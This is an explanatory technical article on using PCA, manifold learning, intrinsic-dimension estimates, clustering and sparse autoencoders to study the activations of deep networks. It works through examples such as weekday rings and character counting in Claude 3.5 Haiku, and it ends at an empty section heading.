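# Dimensionality reduction and manifold learning for exploring the feature spaces of deep networks

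## What is a network's feature space, and what structure might be hidden in it?

A deep neural network processes its input, such as a photograph or a sentence, in a series of layers. Each layer takes in lists of numbers and puts out new lists. These lists carry any fact about the input that affects the network's answer, but one list can hold thousands of numbers, and reading the raw values tells a person almost nothing. Dimensionality reduction is a family of statistical methods that replace long lists with short ones, often of two or three numbers, which can be plotted. Manifold learning is the part of that family designed to find bent shapes in the data, such as curves and curved sheets. Researchers apply these methods to the lists that trained networks produce, often together with clustering, which sorts the lists into groups.

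### From one input to a matrix

Consider the unfinished sentence "the closest constellation to Sirius is". Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, gave seven open-weight language models sentences of this form to find out how the models represent the night sky. A language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token has a place in the sequence, its position, and the model looks up a list of d numbers for it. That list is the starting value of the residual stream at the position, a running total that each layer reads and adds to. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, writes the work of one layer as a sum:

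new activation = old activation + attention update + feedforward update

The attention update brings in information from earlier positions, while the feedforward update depends only on what the position already holds. Networks with this design are called transformers, and they include nearly all current language models.

An activation is the list of numbers at one token position after one layer, so the Sirius sentence yields one activation for each token at each layer. The list's length d is the same at every layer (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta). Many studies keep only the activations at the last token, here "is". Joshi, Bhatt and Modi do this in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) because only the last position has access to the whole prompt.

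A layer's feature space is the space of all its possible activations, with one axis for each of the d numbers in an activation. The Sirius sentence is a single point in it. Running n sentences and stacking their activations as rows gives an n-by-d matrix, which can also be seen as a cloud of n points. Berdnikov and Liokumovich combined 188 stars, constellations and other objects with 25 phrasings, which gave 4,700 rows at every layer. An image network gives one row per picture, and the length of the rows can differ between layers. Some studies average the rows that share a label into a centroid. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) does this for the days of the week, with questions such as "What is three days after Sunday?"

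### Shapes that the cloud can take

If a network only distinguished cats from trucks, its activations might form two clusters with empty space between them. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) cites evidence that images form separate clusters even before a network processes them. Pictures of the same handwritten digit seem to share one region, and the regions for different digits do not touch.

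Clusters can contain smaller clusters. A cluster for animals may split into birds and mammals, and the birds into owls and ducks. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) cites work on language models in which a category takes the form of a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and the levels of a hierarchy lie at right angles to each other. In the animal example, the direction that separates birds from mammals would be perpendicular to the one that separates animals from plants.

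Other properties may be represented as straight directions. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) summarizes this idea, the linear representation hypothesis, as the view that concepts occupy linear directions. With the sky prompts, for example, many of the models have one direction that separates stars from constellations, and it accounts for more of the variation than anything related to the objects' positions.

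Language models represent the days of the week on a circle. A single straight direction could not capture the weekly cycle, in which Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* cites a finding that, in three mid-sized models, the activations for whole numbers follow a kind of helix that repeats with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, keeps count of the characters in a line of text. The model represents the count along a rippled curve, and many attention heads (the separate units that make up the attention update) each contribute part of the curve's bend.

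Reports of curved surfaces are rarer. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found one in the sky data, where the objects lie roughly on a sphere, as they do in the sky. They fitted a linear model to the eight directions in which the cloud spreads most and used it to predict the position of an object they had left out. This worked in all but one of the networks, with median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees. But the sphere nearly vanished from those eight directions when they replaced questions about neighbours in the sky with generic phrases such as "X was named after". So the shape found in a feature space depends on the choice of inputs, which determines the part of the space that the cloud fills.

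### The manifold hypothesis and intrinsic dimension

A manifold is a shape that looks like a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space when you zoom in far enough on any point. Circles, helices and spheres are all manifolds. The manifold hypothesis holds that real data tend to lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. In *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013) give the example of pictures of an object under different lighting and camera angles, and attribute the low dimension to constraints from physical laws.

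Rotating and resizing a 32-by-32-pixel picture of the letter A can produce thousands of different copies. Each copy is a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions, but two numbers, the angle and the size, are enough to identify it, so the intrinsic dimension of the set is two.

A shape can take up more axes than its intrinsic dimension. A circle has intrinsic dimension one, because a single angle locates any point on it, but it takes up two axes. The gap can be larger for the number helix, where one number locates a point but the curve winds through up to two directions for each of its four periods. The survey *Manifold learning* (2023) therefore distinguishes the intrinsic dimension from the embedding dimension, the number of coordinates an algorithm outputs, which may have to be larger. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) warns that intrinsic dimension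 can also differ from covariance rank, the number of straight directions in which the cloud spreads at all.

The popular TwoNN method estimates the intrinsic dimension k from a finite cloud of points. For each point, it divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest. On a k-dimensional manifold with locally even density, the share of points whose ratio is below μ is 1 − μ^(−k), so the median ratio is 2^(1/k). This is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.07 in ten and 1.007 in a hundred. TwoNN estimates k by fitting the formula to the observed ratios.

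The estimates for networks are small. Joshi and colleagues mostly obtained values between 5 and 37 across 28 models whose activations have 768 to 4,096 components, and Mabrok's estimates for six small models are 1 to 3 per cent of the width. The estimate typically rises over the early layers, peaks and then declines. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found this pattern even in an early training checkpoint.

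Schulte and Rügamer dispute that these numbers track intrinsic dimension. Almost every operation in a network is Lipschitz, which means it stretches the distance between two points by at most a fixed factor. Such an operation cannot turn a curve into a surface, so the true dimension can fall from one layer to the next but never rise. Yet the estimates do rise, both in image networks and in the three language models they tested on 10,000 prompts. They attribute the rise to how activations move apart in the early layers. Near and far neighbours recede by similar amounts, which pushes the ratios of their distances towards one and the estimate up. The estimates also closely follow a measure of how evenly the cloud's variance spreads over straight directions.

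The theorem concerns distances that shrink to zero, though, and the points in a finite sample always lie some distance apart. A ribbon looks like a line when that distance is large compared with its width, so a layer that widens the ribbon will raise the estimate without contradicting the theorem. It seems safest to read an estimate of 20 as a description of how activations spread out at the scale of the sample, not as a count of hidden variables.

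The hypothesis can also fail. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) examined the vectors that four open models look up for their tokens, before any layer has acted on them. Around a point on a smooth manifold, the number of neighbours within radius r should grow as a power of r, with the manifold's dimension as the exponent. They tested for abrupt changes in that exponent and rejected the manifold hypothesis at some tokens in all four models. Mabrok, who knows this result, applies the manifold picture to the layers after the lookup.

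### Why random points are nearly equidistant

Low dimension matters because, without it, distances carry little information. Suppose that activations were pure noise, each consisting of d independent draws from the standard normal distribution. The difference between two activations then has variance 2 on every axis, and the squared distance, which is the sum of the d squared differences, has mean 2d and standard deviation √(8d). Its relative spread is therefore √(2/d), and that of the distance itself is about half as large, 1/√(2d). The spread in distance is roughly 40 per cent in three dimensions, so some pairs are close together and others far apart, but only 1.1 per cent when d = 4,096.

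Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, derive a bound that covers the extremes as well. The probability that the squared distance differs from its mean by 20 per cent or more is at most 2·exp(−0.04d/8), which for d = 4,096 is less than three in a billion. Every point is then about equally far from every other, and which one is the nearest neighbour is almost a matter of chance. This does not depend on the bell curve. *Counterintuitive patterns on angles and distances between lattice points* (2023) proves a similar result for grid points in a high-dimensional cube, where almost all triangles with one corner at a given point are nearly isosceles.

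Activations that lie on a low-dimensional manifold avoid the problem. Points on a flat sheet in 4,096 dimensions are the same distances apart as points on a sheet on a table, so some are close together and others far apart. Methods that rely on neighbours can find structure in a network's activations only to the extent that those activations differ from noise.

### Clustering, sparse autoencoders and steering

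A map gives each activation two or three coordinates, and the viewer has to spot any groups. Clustering labels each activation with a group without needing a picture, and it can work in all d dimensions. The result is a partition, meaning that every point belongs to exactly one group.

The best-known clustering method is k-means. The user picks a number of groups, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the points. It then assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing.

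A clustering algorithm set to find k groups returns k groups even if the point cloud has none. It divides an unbroken ring into k arcs, and nobody could tell from the labels alone that the points formed a ring. Some researchers combine clustering with dimensionality reduction, and then it matters which output they interpret. *Manifold Bandits*, for example, uses UMAP to prepare the data for clustering, and expressly not as visual evidence of global geometry.

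A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than d, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. For example, the Sirius activation might be 3.1 times one direction plus 1.8 times another, plus a small error. Researchers then find other inputs whose activations use the same directions and name each direction for what those inputs have in common, such as "astronomy" or "names of stars". This design suits concepts that lie along straight lines. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) examines whether it also works for curved ones.

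Maps, clusters and dictionaries can describe a shape in the feature space, but they don't show whether it affects what the network does. To test this, researchers use steering. They change an activation while the network runs, for instance by shifting the one for Monday towards the one for Tuesday, and observe the effect on later layers and the output. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports that moving activations along the curves for colour and temperature changes the model's descriptions smoothly and predictably, which is better evidence that the curves matter than a picture of them.

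### The methods, and a limit that they share

Karl Pearson (1901) and Harold Hotelling (1933) developed principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance. In 1952 Warren Torgerson showed how to recover a configuration of points from the distances between them, the basis of multidimensional scaling. Independent component analysis (ICA), which Pierre Comon set out in 1994, looks for directions whose values are statistically independent. PCA works well on data near a flat subspace but badly on data near a curved manifold, as Fefferman and colleagues note, and much of the later work tries to fix this. Kernel PCA (1998), by Bernhard Schölkopf, Alexander Smola and Klaus-Robert Müller, applies PCA after a nonlinear transformation of the data. Two methods from 2000 use the relations between neighbouring points to trace a curved manifold. Isomap adds up short distances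 between neighbours to measure distance along the manifold, then applies multidimensional scaling. Locally linear embedding (LLE) describes each point as a weighted combination of its neighbours and preserves the weights. t-SNE (2008), by Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton, largely gives up on preserving long distances in order to keep neighbours together. UMAP (2018), by Leland McInnes, John Healy and James Melville, pursues much the same aim using a graph of neighbours.

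No method can draw a flat picture that keeps all distances. Three equidistant points form a triangle, but a fourth point at that same distance from each of them must lie outside the plane, which makes a tetrahedron. In general, n + 1 equidistant points are the corners of a regular simplex and need n dimensions. HiSee's *Regular Simplices*, a page from a visualisation project, recommends these shapes as a benchmark for projection algorithms because we know in advance what the picture should look like.

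The flat drawing of four equidistant points with the least distortion is a square, whose diagonals are 1.41 times as long as its sides. For a thousand equidistant points, let the smallest distance on the map be 1 and the largest D. Discs of radius ½ around the points do not overlap, and they all fit inside a disc of radius D + ½ around any one point. Comparing areas gives 1,000 × ¼ ≤ (D + ½)², so D is at least 15.3. Some pair of activations will therefore appear at least 15 times as far apart as another pair, although the two distances are equal in the feature space.

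Real samples can come close to this case. Hall, Marron and Neeman (2005), in *Geometric representation of high dimension, low sample size data*, showed that a small sample in a space of very many dimensions tends to lie at the corners of a regular simplex, as the calculation for random points suggests. Abramson and Goldstein, in *A Statistical Characterization of Regular Simplices*, proved that p + 1 points in p dimensions form a regular simplex exactly when their variance is the same in every direction and their coordinates are uncorrelated. PCA therefore cannot find a plane that captures more of the variance than any other. A map of such points will still show some pairs closer together than others, but the points are all equally far apart in the original space, so those differences come from the method.

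## How does PCA summarise activations, and what does it leave out?

PCA projects activations onto a few directions, chosen to keep as much of the variance as possible. Researchers often try it first because it is fast and has no settings to tune. It also gives the share of variance kept, which is easy to mistake for the share of important information kept.

### The calculation

Start from the n-by-d matrix with one activation per row. Average the rows and subtract that average from each of them, so that the cloud is centred on the origin. Call the result Z. The covariance matrix is

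C = ZᵀZ / (n − 1)

The covariance matrix has d rows and d columns. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the activations along the d axes, and each off-diagonal entry measures how much the activations along two axes rise and fall together.

Now pick any direction, written as a vector v of length 1. A centred activation z has the coordinate z·v along it, and the variance of these coordinates over the whole cloud is vᵀCv. PCA looks for the v that makes this as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero, while holding the length of v at 1, gives

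Cv = λv

So v must be an eigenvector of C, a direction that C stretches without turning. Multiplying both sides of Cv = λv by vᵀ shows that the variance along v equals the eigenvalue λ, the factor by which C stretches v. The first principal component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and the later components follow in order of decreasing eigenvalue, each at right angles to the ones before it. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance, so component k accounts for a share λₖ / (λ₁ + … + λ_d) of it. Plotting each activation at (z·v₁, z·v₂) gives a two-dimensional map.

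This plane is also the one closest to the points, as measured by the sum of squared distances. An activation's squared distance from the centre is fixed, and by Pythagoras it equals the squared distance along the plane plus the squared distance to the plane. Maximizing the sum of the first over all activations therefore minimizes the sum of the second.

A small example can be worked out by hand. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, and there are two activations for each of the labels A, B and C.

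| Label | Activation | Centred | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 8) | (1, 3) | 2.83 | −1.41 |
| A | (1, 4) | (−3, −1) | −2.83 | −1.41 |
| B | (6, 7) | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 0 |
| B | (2, 3) | (−2, −2) | −2.83 | 0 |
| C | (7, 6) | (3, 1) | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| C | (3, 2) | (−1, −3) | −2.83 | 1.41 |

The average activation is (4, 5), and subtracting it gives the third column. The squares of each centred coordinate add up to 28, and the products of the two centred coordinates add up to 20. Dividing by n − 1 = 5 gives variances of 5.6 and a covariance of 4. Multiplying the covariance matrix by (1, 1) gives (9.6, 9.6), and by (1, −1) gives (1.6, −1.6), so (1, 1) and (1, −1) are eigenvectors with eigenvalues 9.6 and 1.6. Dividing each vector by √2 gives it length 1. The eigenvalues add up to 11.2, so the first component holds 86 per cent of the variance and the second 14 per cent.

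The first component carries no information about the labels, because each label has one point at 2.83 and one at −2.83 on it. The second component puts A, B and C in the correct order. Keeping only the first component would therefore preserve 86 per cent of the variance but lose all information about the labels.

### Averaging first

Many studies avoid this problem by running PCA on the centroids of the labels instead of on individual activations. In the example, the centroids are (3, 6), (4, 5) and (5, 4). They lie on a straight line in the direction (1, −1), so this direction becomes the first component, and its share of the variance rises from 14 to 100 per cent. The share rises because averaging removes the variation within each label, which was most of the total.

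The covariance of all the activations is the sum of a between-label part B and a within-label part W. Averaging m independent activations per label leaves B unchanged and divides W by m, so PCA on the centroids uses a covariance of roughly B + W/m. If the label accounts for 1 per cent of the variance among individual activations and each centroid averages 1,000 of them, the other 99 per cent shrinks to 0.099 per cent of the original variance. The label then accounts for 1/1.099, or 91 per cent, of the variance among centroids.

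The number of labels also limits the number of components. K centroids, one per label, span at most K − 1 dimensions, so with two centroids the first component always explains 100 per cent of the variance, and nine centroids give at most eight components. A small number of components is notable only when there are many more labels than components.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) gives a sensible reason for averaging activations before PCA. Running PCA on the activations from every individual game would have mixed variation between games and conditions with the round-by-round structure under study. But the result describes how labels differ on average, and individual activations may be far less clearly separated by label.

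In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on six sets of facts about people, one set after another, and then averaged its activations for questions about each set. In a suitably chosen plane, the six averages lay on a nearly straight line in the order of training, but individual activations from different sets overlapped substantially. A linear classifier could still tell people in the first set from people in the last with over 90 per cent accuracy, so the individual activations contained information about training order that the plots mostly hid.

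### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

The Anthropic study *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* is the most thorough example of PCA on centroids in a working language model. Old emails and source code often have a fixed line width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict the line breaks. To do this, it needs to track how many characters are already on the current line, although its input tokens don't come with their lengths.

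The researchers stripped the line breaks from a body of prose and put new ones in at fixed widths, from 15 to 150 characters. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on the result and grouped its layer-2 activations by the number of characters since the last line break. Averaging each group gave 150 vectors, one for each count from 1 to 150. The first six principal components from PCA capture 95 per cent of the variance in these vectors. Plotted on the first three components, the averages form a twisting curve that resembles a helix, and components four to six show a more complicated twist.

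The variance among the 150 centroids could have been spread over as many as 149 components, so finding 95 per cent of it in just six is a meaningful result about the averages. The same six components could hold a far smaller share of the variance among individual activations. Individual activations also encode the count less precisely than the thin curve suggests. Classifiers trained to read the count from single activations after layer 1 were typically off by about five characters.

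A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart while all the activations stay about equally long. On a straight line, 150 evenly spaced counts would need either tiny gaps, which noise would swamp, or an enormous range of values. A linear regression still predicts the count very well (R² of 0.985), so a good linear fit doesn't show that the counts lie on a straight line. The researchers also found an attention head that rotates the curve for the current count until each count lines up with a line width slightly larger than itself. The rotation raises the best cosine similarity between the count and width directions from about 0.25 to nearly 1, and the head then responds when the end of the line is near.

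Curves can appear in PCA plots of ordered data for reasons that have little to do with the network, so much of the evidence here comes from the interventions. In one, the researchers erased the leading components from an early layer and compared the effect with that of erasing the same number of random directions. The model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. In another, they took a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long, subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for some other count. Making this swap only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The model therefore uses the subspace found with PCA, at least for this task.

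PCA also helped show how the network decides whether to break a line. Near the end of the network, the researchers averaged activations by the number of characters remaining in the line and by the length of the next word. In the PCA plot, these two quantities lie in perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, scores based on this boundary were higher for a randomly chosen line break than for a randomly chosen other token 91 per cent of the time.

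The researchers discovered that the model counts characters by another method, before they applied PCA. They first tried training classifiers and swapping activations, without much success. A relative of the sparse autoencoder, with a dictionary of 10 million directions, then led them to the character count. Ten of those directions respond to overlapping ranges of the count. The researchers then knew which averages to take, and used PCA to see the shape those averages form.

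### Ordered values and the night sky

*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) tested whether other ordered quantities look like this. The study averaged activations from three open models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B), grouped by bracket nesting depth, Python indentation, table row and column, and the size of a number rounded down to a power of ten.

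For bracket depth and table columns, the first component held more than 90 per cent of the variance among the averages in all three models. The bracket result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first component would hold 100 per cent of the variance if ten averages coincided and an eleventh stood apart. The averages would then represent only whether the current position was inside a bracket. Gemma-2-2B is close to this case, since its average for depth 0 points in a different direction from those for depths 2 to 10, which are almost identical. Bassi and Tomar read this as a one-dimensional manifold with an outlier.

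Numbers gave the opposite result. Their averages needed four or five components to reach 90 per cent of the variance and showed no clear order in the plot. Yet a linear regression could predict the size of unseen numbers fairly well (R² of 0.54 to 0.69, at the best layer of each model), so the activations contained an order that PCA did not display. In all these tasks, the researchers supplied the labels and PCA displayed their geometry; it did not find the quantities by itself. Replacing the top three components with those from a token with a different label sharply reduced the classifiers' accuracy, while replacing three random directions usually did almost nothing. This shows where the information is but, as Bassi and Tomar point out, not whether the models use it when they generate text.

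The night-sky study comes closer to using PCA to discover structure. Berdnikov and Liokumovich ran PCA on the activations from every prompt without averaging them, so differences in phrasing and everything else that varied also affected the components. In many of the models, the sphere still appeared in components two to four, behind only the star-constellation direction. In the best cases, their regression on the leading components explained 65 to 85 per cent of the variation in the positions of held-out objects.

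PCA captured the sphere in a few directions without using any information about the sky, but recognizing the sphere required the regression, which used the known coordinates. The researchers also tested for an alternative shape, a flat star chart. Such a chart has an edge where the sky wraps around, so one of its coordinates jumps there. They found no sign of that coordinate in the leading components.

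The researchers also chose their prompts based on results. An earlier, more varied set had done worse, and they kept the phrasings about close neighbours at night. In gpt-oss-120b, the sphere was much harder to read from the leading components, but when prompted directly for coordinates, the model placed over 70 per cent of the objects within one degree. A model can therefore contain accurate spatial information that the leading principal components don't clearly show.

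### When a few large numbers take over

Variance depends on squared distances, so one very long activation can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Language models routinely produce such activations. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found individual values within activations up to 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, these values occur on two fixed axes out of thousands, at the first token of the text and at the first full stop or line break. They barely change with the input, and the model relies on them as a kind of constant.

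*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced massive activations to a single axis in the input to one feedforward layer, which acts as a switch. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that, once a massive activation has appeared, its direction hardly changes between inputs or through the following layers.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved what this does to a matrix of activations. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Then the leading direction holds at least

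M + αR

out of a total of M + R, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other activations line up with the first. Take 1,000 tokens, with the first activation 1,000 times as long as each of the rest. M is then a million and R is 999, so one direction holds at least 99.9 per cent of the squared length, whatever the other 999 tokens are doing. They found first-token activations of about this relative size, or larger, in several models. When they blocked the update that creates the large activation in Llama 3 8B, the collapse into one direction did not happen.

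The theorem concerns an uncentred matrix, but centring does not help much when one of n points is an outlier, because subtracting the average removes only about 1/n of the outlier's squared length. Centring does help if every row contains the same large number, because the subtraction cancels it. Studies that keep only the last token of each prompt mostly avoid the problem, because they leave the first token out of the matrix.

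This may affect one of the ordinal results. In Qwen3-4B, the first component's share of the variance for indentation and table rows jumps to almost 100 per cent in the middle layers, while in the Gemma models it stays at roughly 45 to 65 per cent. Bassi and Tomar attribute this to the architectures organizing the manifold differently. But Qwen3-4B has no special token to mark the start of a text, so its large activation may fall on an ordinary token, which could carry a label such as row 0. A few such tokens in the average for one label would produce the same jump even if the activations had no ordering. Repeating the PCA without the first token would show whether this is the cause.

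In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) used two remedies on GPT-2 and LLaMa, either dropping the first token or rescaling every activation to length 1. Rescaling also stops the later layers, whose activations are longer, from dominating a plot of several layers, but it removes any information in the lengths.

PCA also depends on the units of each axis. If the first coordinate in the worked example is multiplied by 10, the first component nearly coincides with the first axis and accounts for 99.5 per cent of the variance. Yet in a simple network, dividing the next layer's weights for that axis by 10 would keep the output exactly the same. Dividing each axis by its standard deviation removes this dependence on units, but it also inflates axes that carry mostly noise. There is no neutral choice, and a PCA plot means little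 unless its makers state which tokens they used, whether they averaged and how they scaled.

### Features that matter but vary little

Even without these problems, a network may give some of its important features very little variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this in small networks whose important features they knew in advance. They trained the networks to report two features of lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one particular entry, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other entries were ones. The two features were independent, each had its own output, and the networks learned both perfectly.

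In their follow-up, *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard one for only about 5 per cent. A plot of the first two components shows two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard one. A reader would conclude from this plot that the network does something very simple. When the researchers kept only the first two components, the network's output was still perfectly accurate for the easy feature but at chance for the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature did not improve until they kept at least four components.

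The hard feature's low variance did not mean that the network used it less. Pushing the activations along either feature's direction flipped the network's answer for that feature without changing its answer for the other, except when the push was extremely large. Flipping the answer for the hard feature took a smaller push.

Easy features end up with more variance than hard ones, partly because networks learn them first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. There are also more ways to compute a hard feature, so its variance can spread over several patterns. Features present in 10 per cent of the training data got less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of it. Adding more easy features moved the hard one to later and later components.

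The bias sometimes favours the harder feature. In one set of image experiments, residual networks (a common design for vision) gave more variance to an object's shape than to its colour, although they learned shape most slowly. So no simple correction would turn variance into importance. Ignoring variance would not work either, because most low-variance directions in these small networks are noise.

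Large language models show a related gap, and it can be extreme. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, studied six models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. In the final layer of GPT-2 small, two of the 768 directions carry 90 per cent of the variance. Removing the variation along those two, while keeping the average, did no visible harm to the predictions on a sample text. Keeping only the top 32 components, which hold 99 per cent of the variance, raised the model's perplexity from 29.3 to 269. (Perplexity here measures prediction error, as roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between; t-SNE has a setting with the same name.)

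Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, found a similar result in GPT-2's middle layers. Keeping 256 components preserved about 99.9 per cent of the variance, but perplexity still rose from 47 to 145.

Quemy also shifted activations in GPT-2's final layer by a fixed amount in different directions and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. Random directions changed them by 0.56 nats on average, the eight directions of greatest variance by only 0.12, and the eight directions to which the output was most sensitive by 6.0. The large, nearly constant activations probably explain this result also. The model depends on their average value, but their fluctuations around it, though small compared with that average, account for most of the variance and have little effect on the output.

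GPT-2 is the worst case, though. In the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models, the variance is spread widely, and the high-variance directions roughly coincide with those that most affect the output. All six models need 70 to 90 per cent of their dimensions to predict text within 5 per cent of their normal perplexity, which is far more than a two-dimensional plot can summarize.

This is compatible with the six-dimensional subspace for counting characters, because the number of dimensions needed depends on the task. Quemy found that six learned coordinates from a middle layer of GPT-2 were enough to predict fairly well how uncertain the model was about the next token, but recovering its full predictions took hundreds. PCA on all the activations ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, whatever the cause, while PCA on well-chosen averages can isolate the few directions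 used for one task.

Interventions only partly make up for this. They can confirm that a component matters, as they did for Claude's line breaks. But Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually use tools such as PCA to decide where to intervene, so they may never test a feature that is missing from the leading components.

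## What does a ring or curve in a PCA plot prove?

PCA can also mislead in the opposite way, by showing a striking shape that has little to do with how the network works. It produces curves from almost any data that change gradually, so a ring of weekday centroids or an arch of historical-year centroids doesn't prove that the network represents time as a continuous quantity and computes with it. The network may have absorbed the shape from the statistics of its training text without using it for anything. Or it may have just seven separate states for the weekdays, and the segments that researchers drew between them to complete the ring may represent nothing.

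### Curves from a random walk

Some researchers visualize the path a network takes during training by running PCA on weights saved at many points along the way. The first two components often hold most of the variance. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) worked out what the same procedure gives for a random walk, where every step goes in a random direction and there is no structure to find.

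Suppose the walk has n positions in a space with far more than n dimensions. Its random steps have nearly equal lengths, which we take to be 1, and are nearly at right angles to each other, for the same reason that random points are nearly equidistant. Let Z be the centred matrix with one position per row. The eigenvectors of the n-by-n matrix ZZᵀ give the positions' coordinates along each principal component, up to a scale factor, and its eigenvalues are proportional to the variances.

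Let D be the matrix that subtracts each row of Z from the next one. The rows of DZ are the steps, and because these have length 1 and are at right angles,

DZZᵀDᵀ = I

where I is the identity matrix. It follows that ZZᵀ has the same eigenvectors as DᵀD, and that its eigenvalues are the reciprocals. (The exception is the constant eigenvector, which centring removes.) DᵀD is easy to work with. Applied to a list of numbers u, it replaces every entry uₜ, except the two at the ends, with

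2uₜ − uₜ₋₁ − uₜ₊₁

Now try a cosine, uₜ = cos(at). Since cos(at − a) + cos(at + a) = 2 cos(a) cos(at), the expression comes to 2(1 − cos a) times uₜ, so the cosine is an eigenvector. The two ends of the walk fit as well if the cosine starts half a step late and a = πk/n for a whole number k. The variance along component k is therefore proportional to

1 / [2(1 − cos(πk/n))] ≈ n² / (π²k²)

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so in a long walk component k holds a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component holds 61 per cent, the second 15 and the third 7. The first twelve components together hold 95 per cent, even if the walk is in thousands of dimensions.

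The plot looks just as orderly. Each coordinate is a cosine of time with an amplitude proportional to 1/k. With θ = πt/n, the first two coordinates are cos θ and ½ cos 2θ. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the second coordinate equals the first squared, minus ½, so the plot of these two components is a parabola. Other pairs of components give S-shapes and loops. All of these are Lissajous curves, the figures traced by a point that oscillates at different frequencies along two axes. On three components, the walk forms a twisted arch that could be mistaken for part of a helix.

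Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and it matched these curves very closely. The steps can follow any distribution with zero mean and finite variance, as long as they spread over many more directions than there are steps. If the walk also drifts steadily one way, the first component captures the drift and the rest behave as before. The researchers then compared this with real training runs of a linear image classifier and of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and found that the variances resembled those of a random walk with drift. Although both networks did learn, a smooth path in a PCA plot is not evidence of learning.

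A random walk can even produce a ring if its last step returns to the starting point. The same calculation then gives a sine and a cosine of equal variance for each frequency, so the first two components trace a circle and account for 61 per cent of the variance.

These shares are also a useful baseline for plots of centroids. A random walk with 150 positions has 91 per cent of its variance in six components, so the 95 per cent that Anthropic's researchers found in six components for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku is less remarkable than it looks.

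### Smooth data and shifted copies

This can also happen with data that are not random. Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) showed that PCA finds oscillating components in signals that are merely smooth in time or space, or that are shifted copies of one another. Dyer and Kording's commentary on the paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), relates this to the much older finding that PCA on photographs produces waves because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

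In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) gave a simple demonstration of how shifts affect PCA. He drew 50 random numbers, repeated each five times to make a jagged list of 250, and produced 1,000 copies, each shifted by a random amount. The principal components of the copies are sine and cosine waves, although the list itself contains no oscillation. Random shifts make the covariance between two positions in the list depend only on the distance between them, which is enough to produce waves.

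PCA uses only the covariances, so it cannot distinguish data sets that share them. Dyer and Kording illustrate this with a bell-shaped cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and a line drawing of a dinosaur, which all have the same principal components.

Phantom oscillations have a recognizable pattern. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, describe it as a series of components, each with its own frequency, with the lower frequencies explaining more variance. A curve that fits this pattern should be compared with chance. *The purposeful drunkard*, an online essay, treats the random walk as the null hypothesis for any ordered data in which each state builds on the one before.

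Still, a curve that the method produces can carry information. The parabola turns around halfway through a random walk only if the walk moves at a constant rate. If a network instead makes all its random steps in the first fifth of the record and then stops changing, the calculated turning point falls about 13 per cent of the way through the record, much closer to the middle of the changes than to the middle of the elapsed time. The first component then roughly tracks how far the network has developed. When training proceeds in stages, the bends may help to locate them. This seems to work in some cases, though nobody has fully proved that it should. Confirming that a bend marks a stage would require independent evidence, such as a jump in performance on some task.

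### Rings from word statistics

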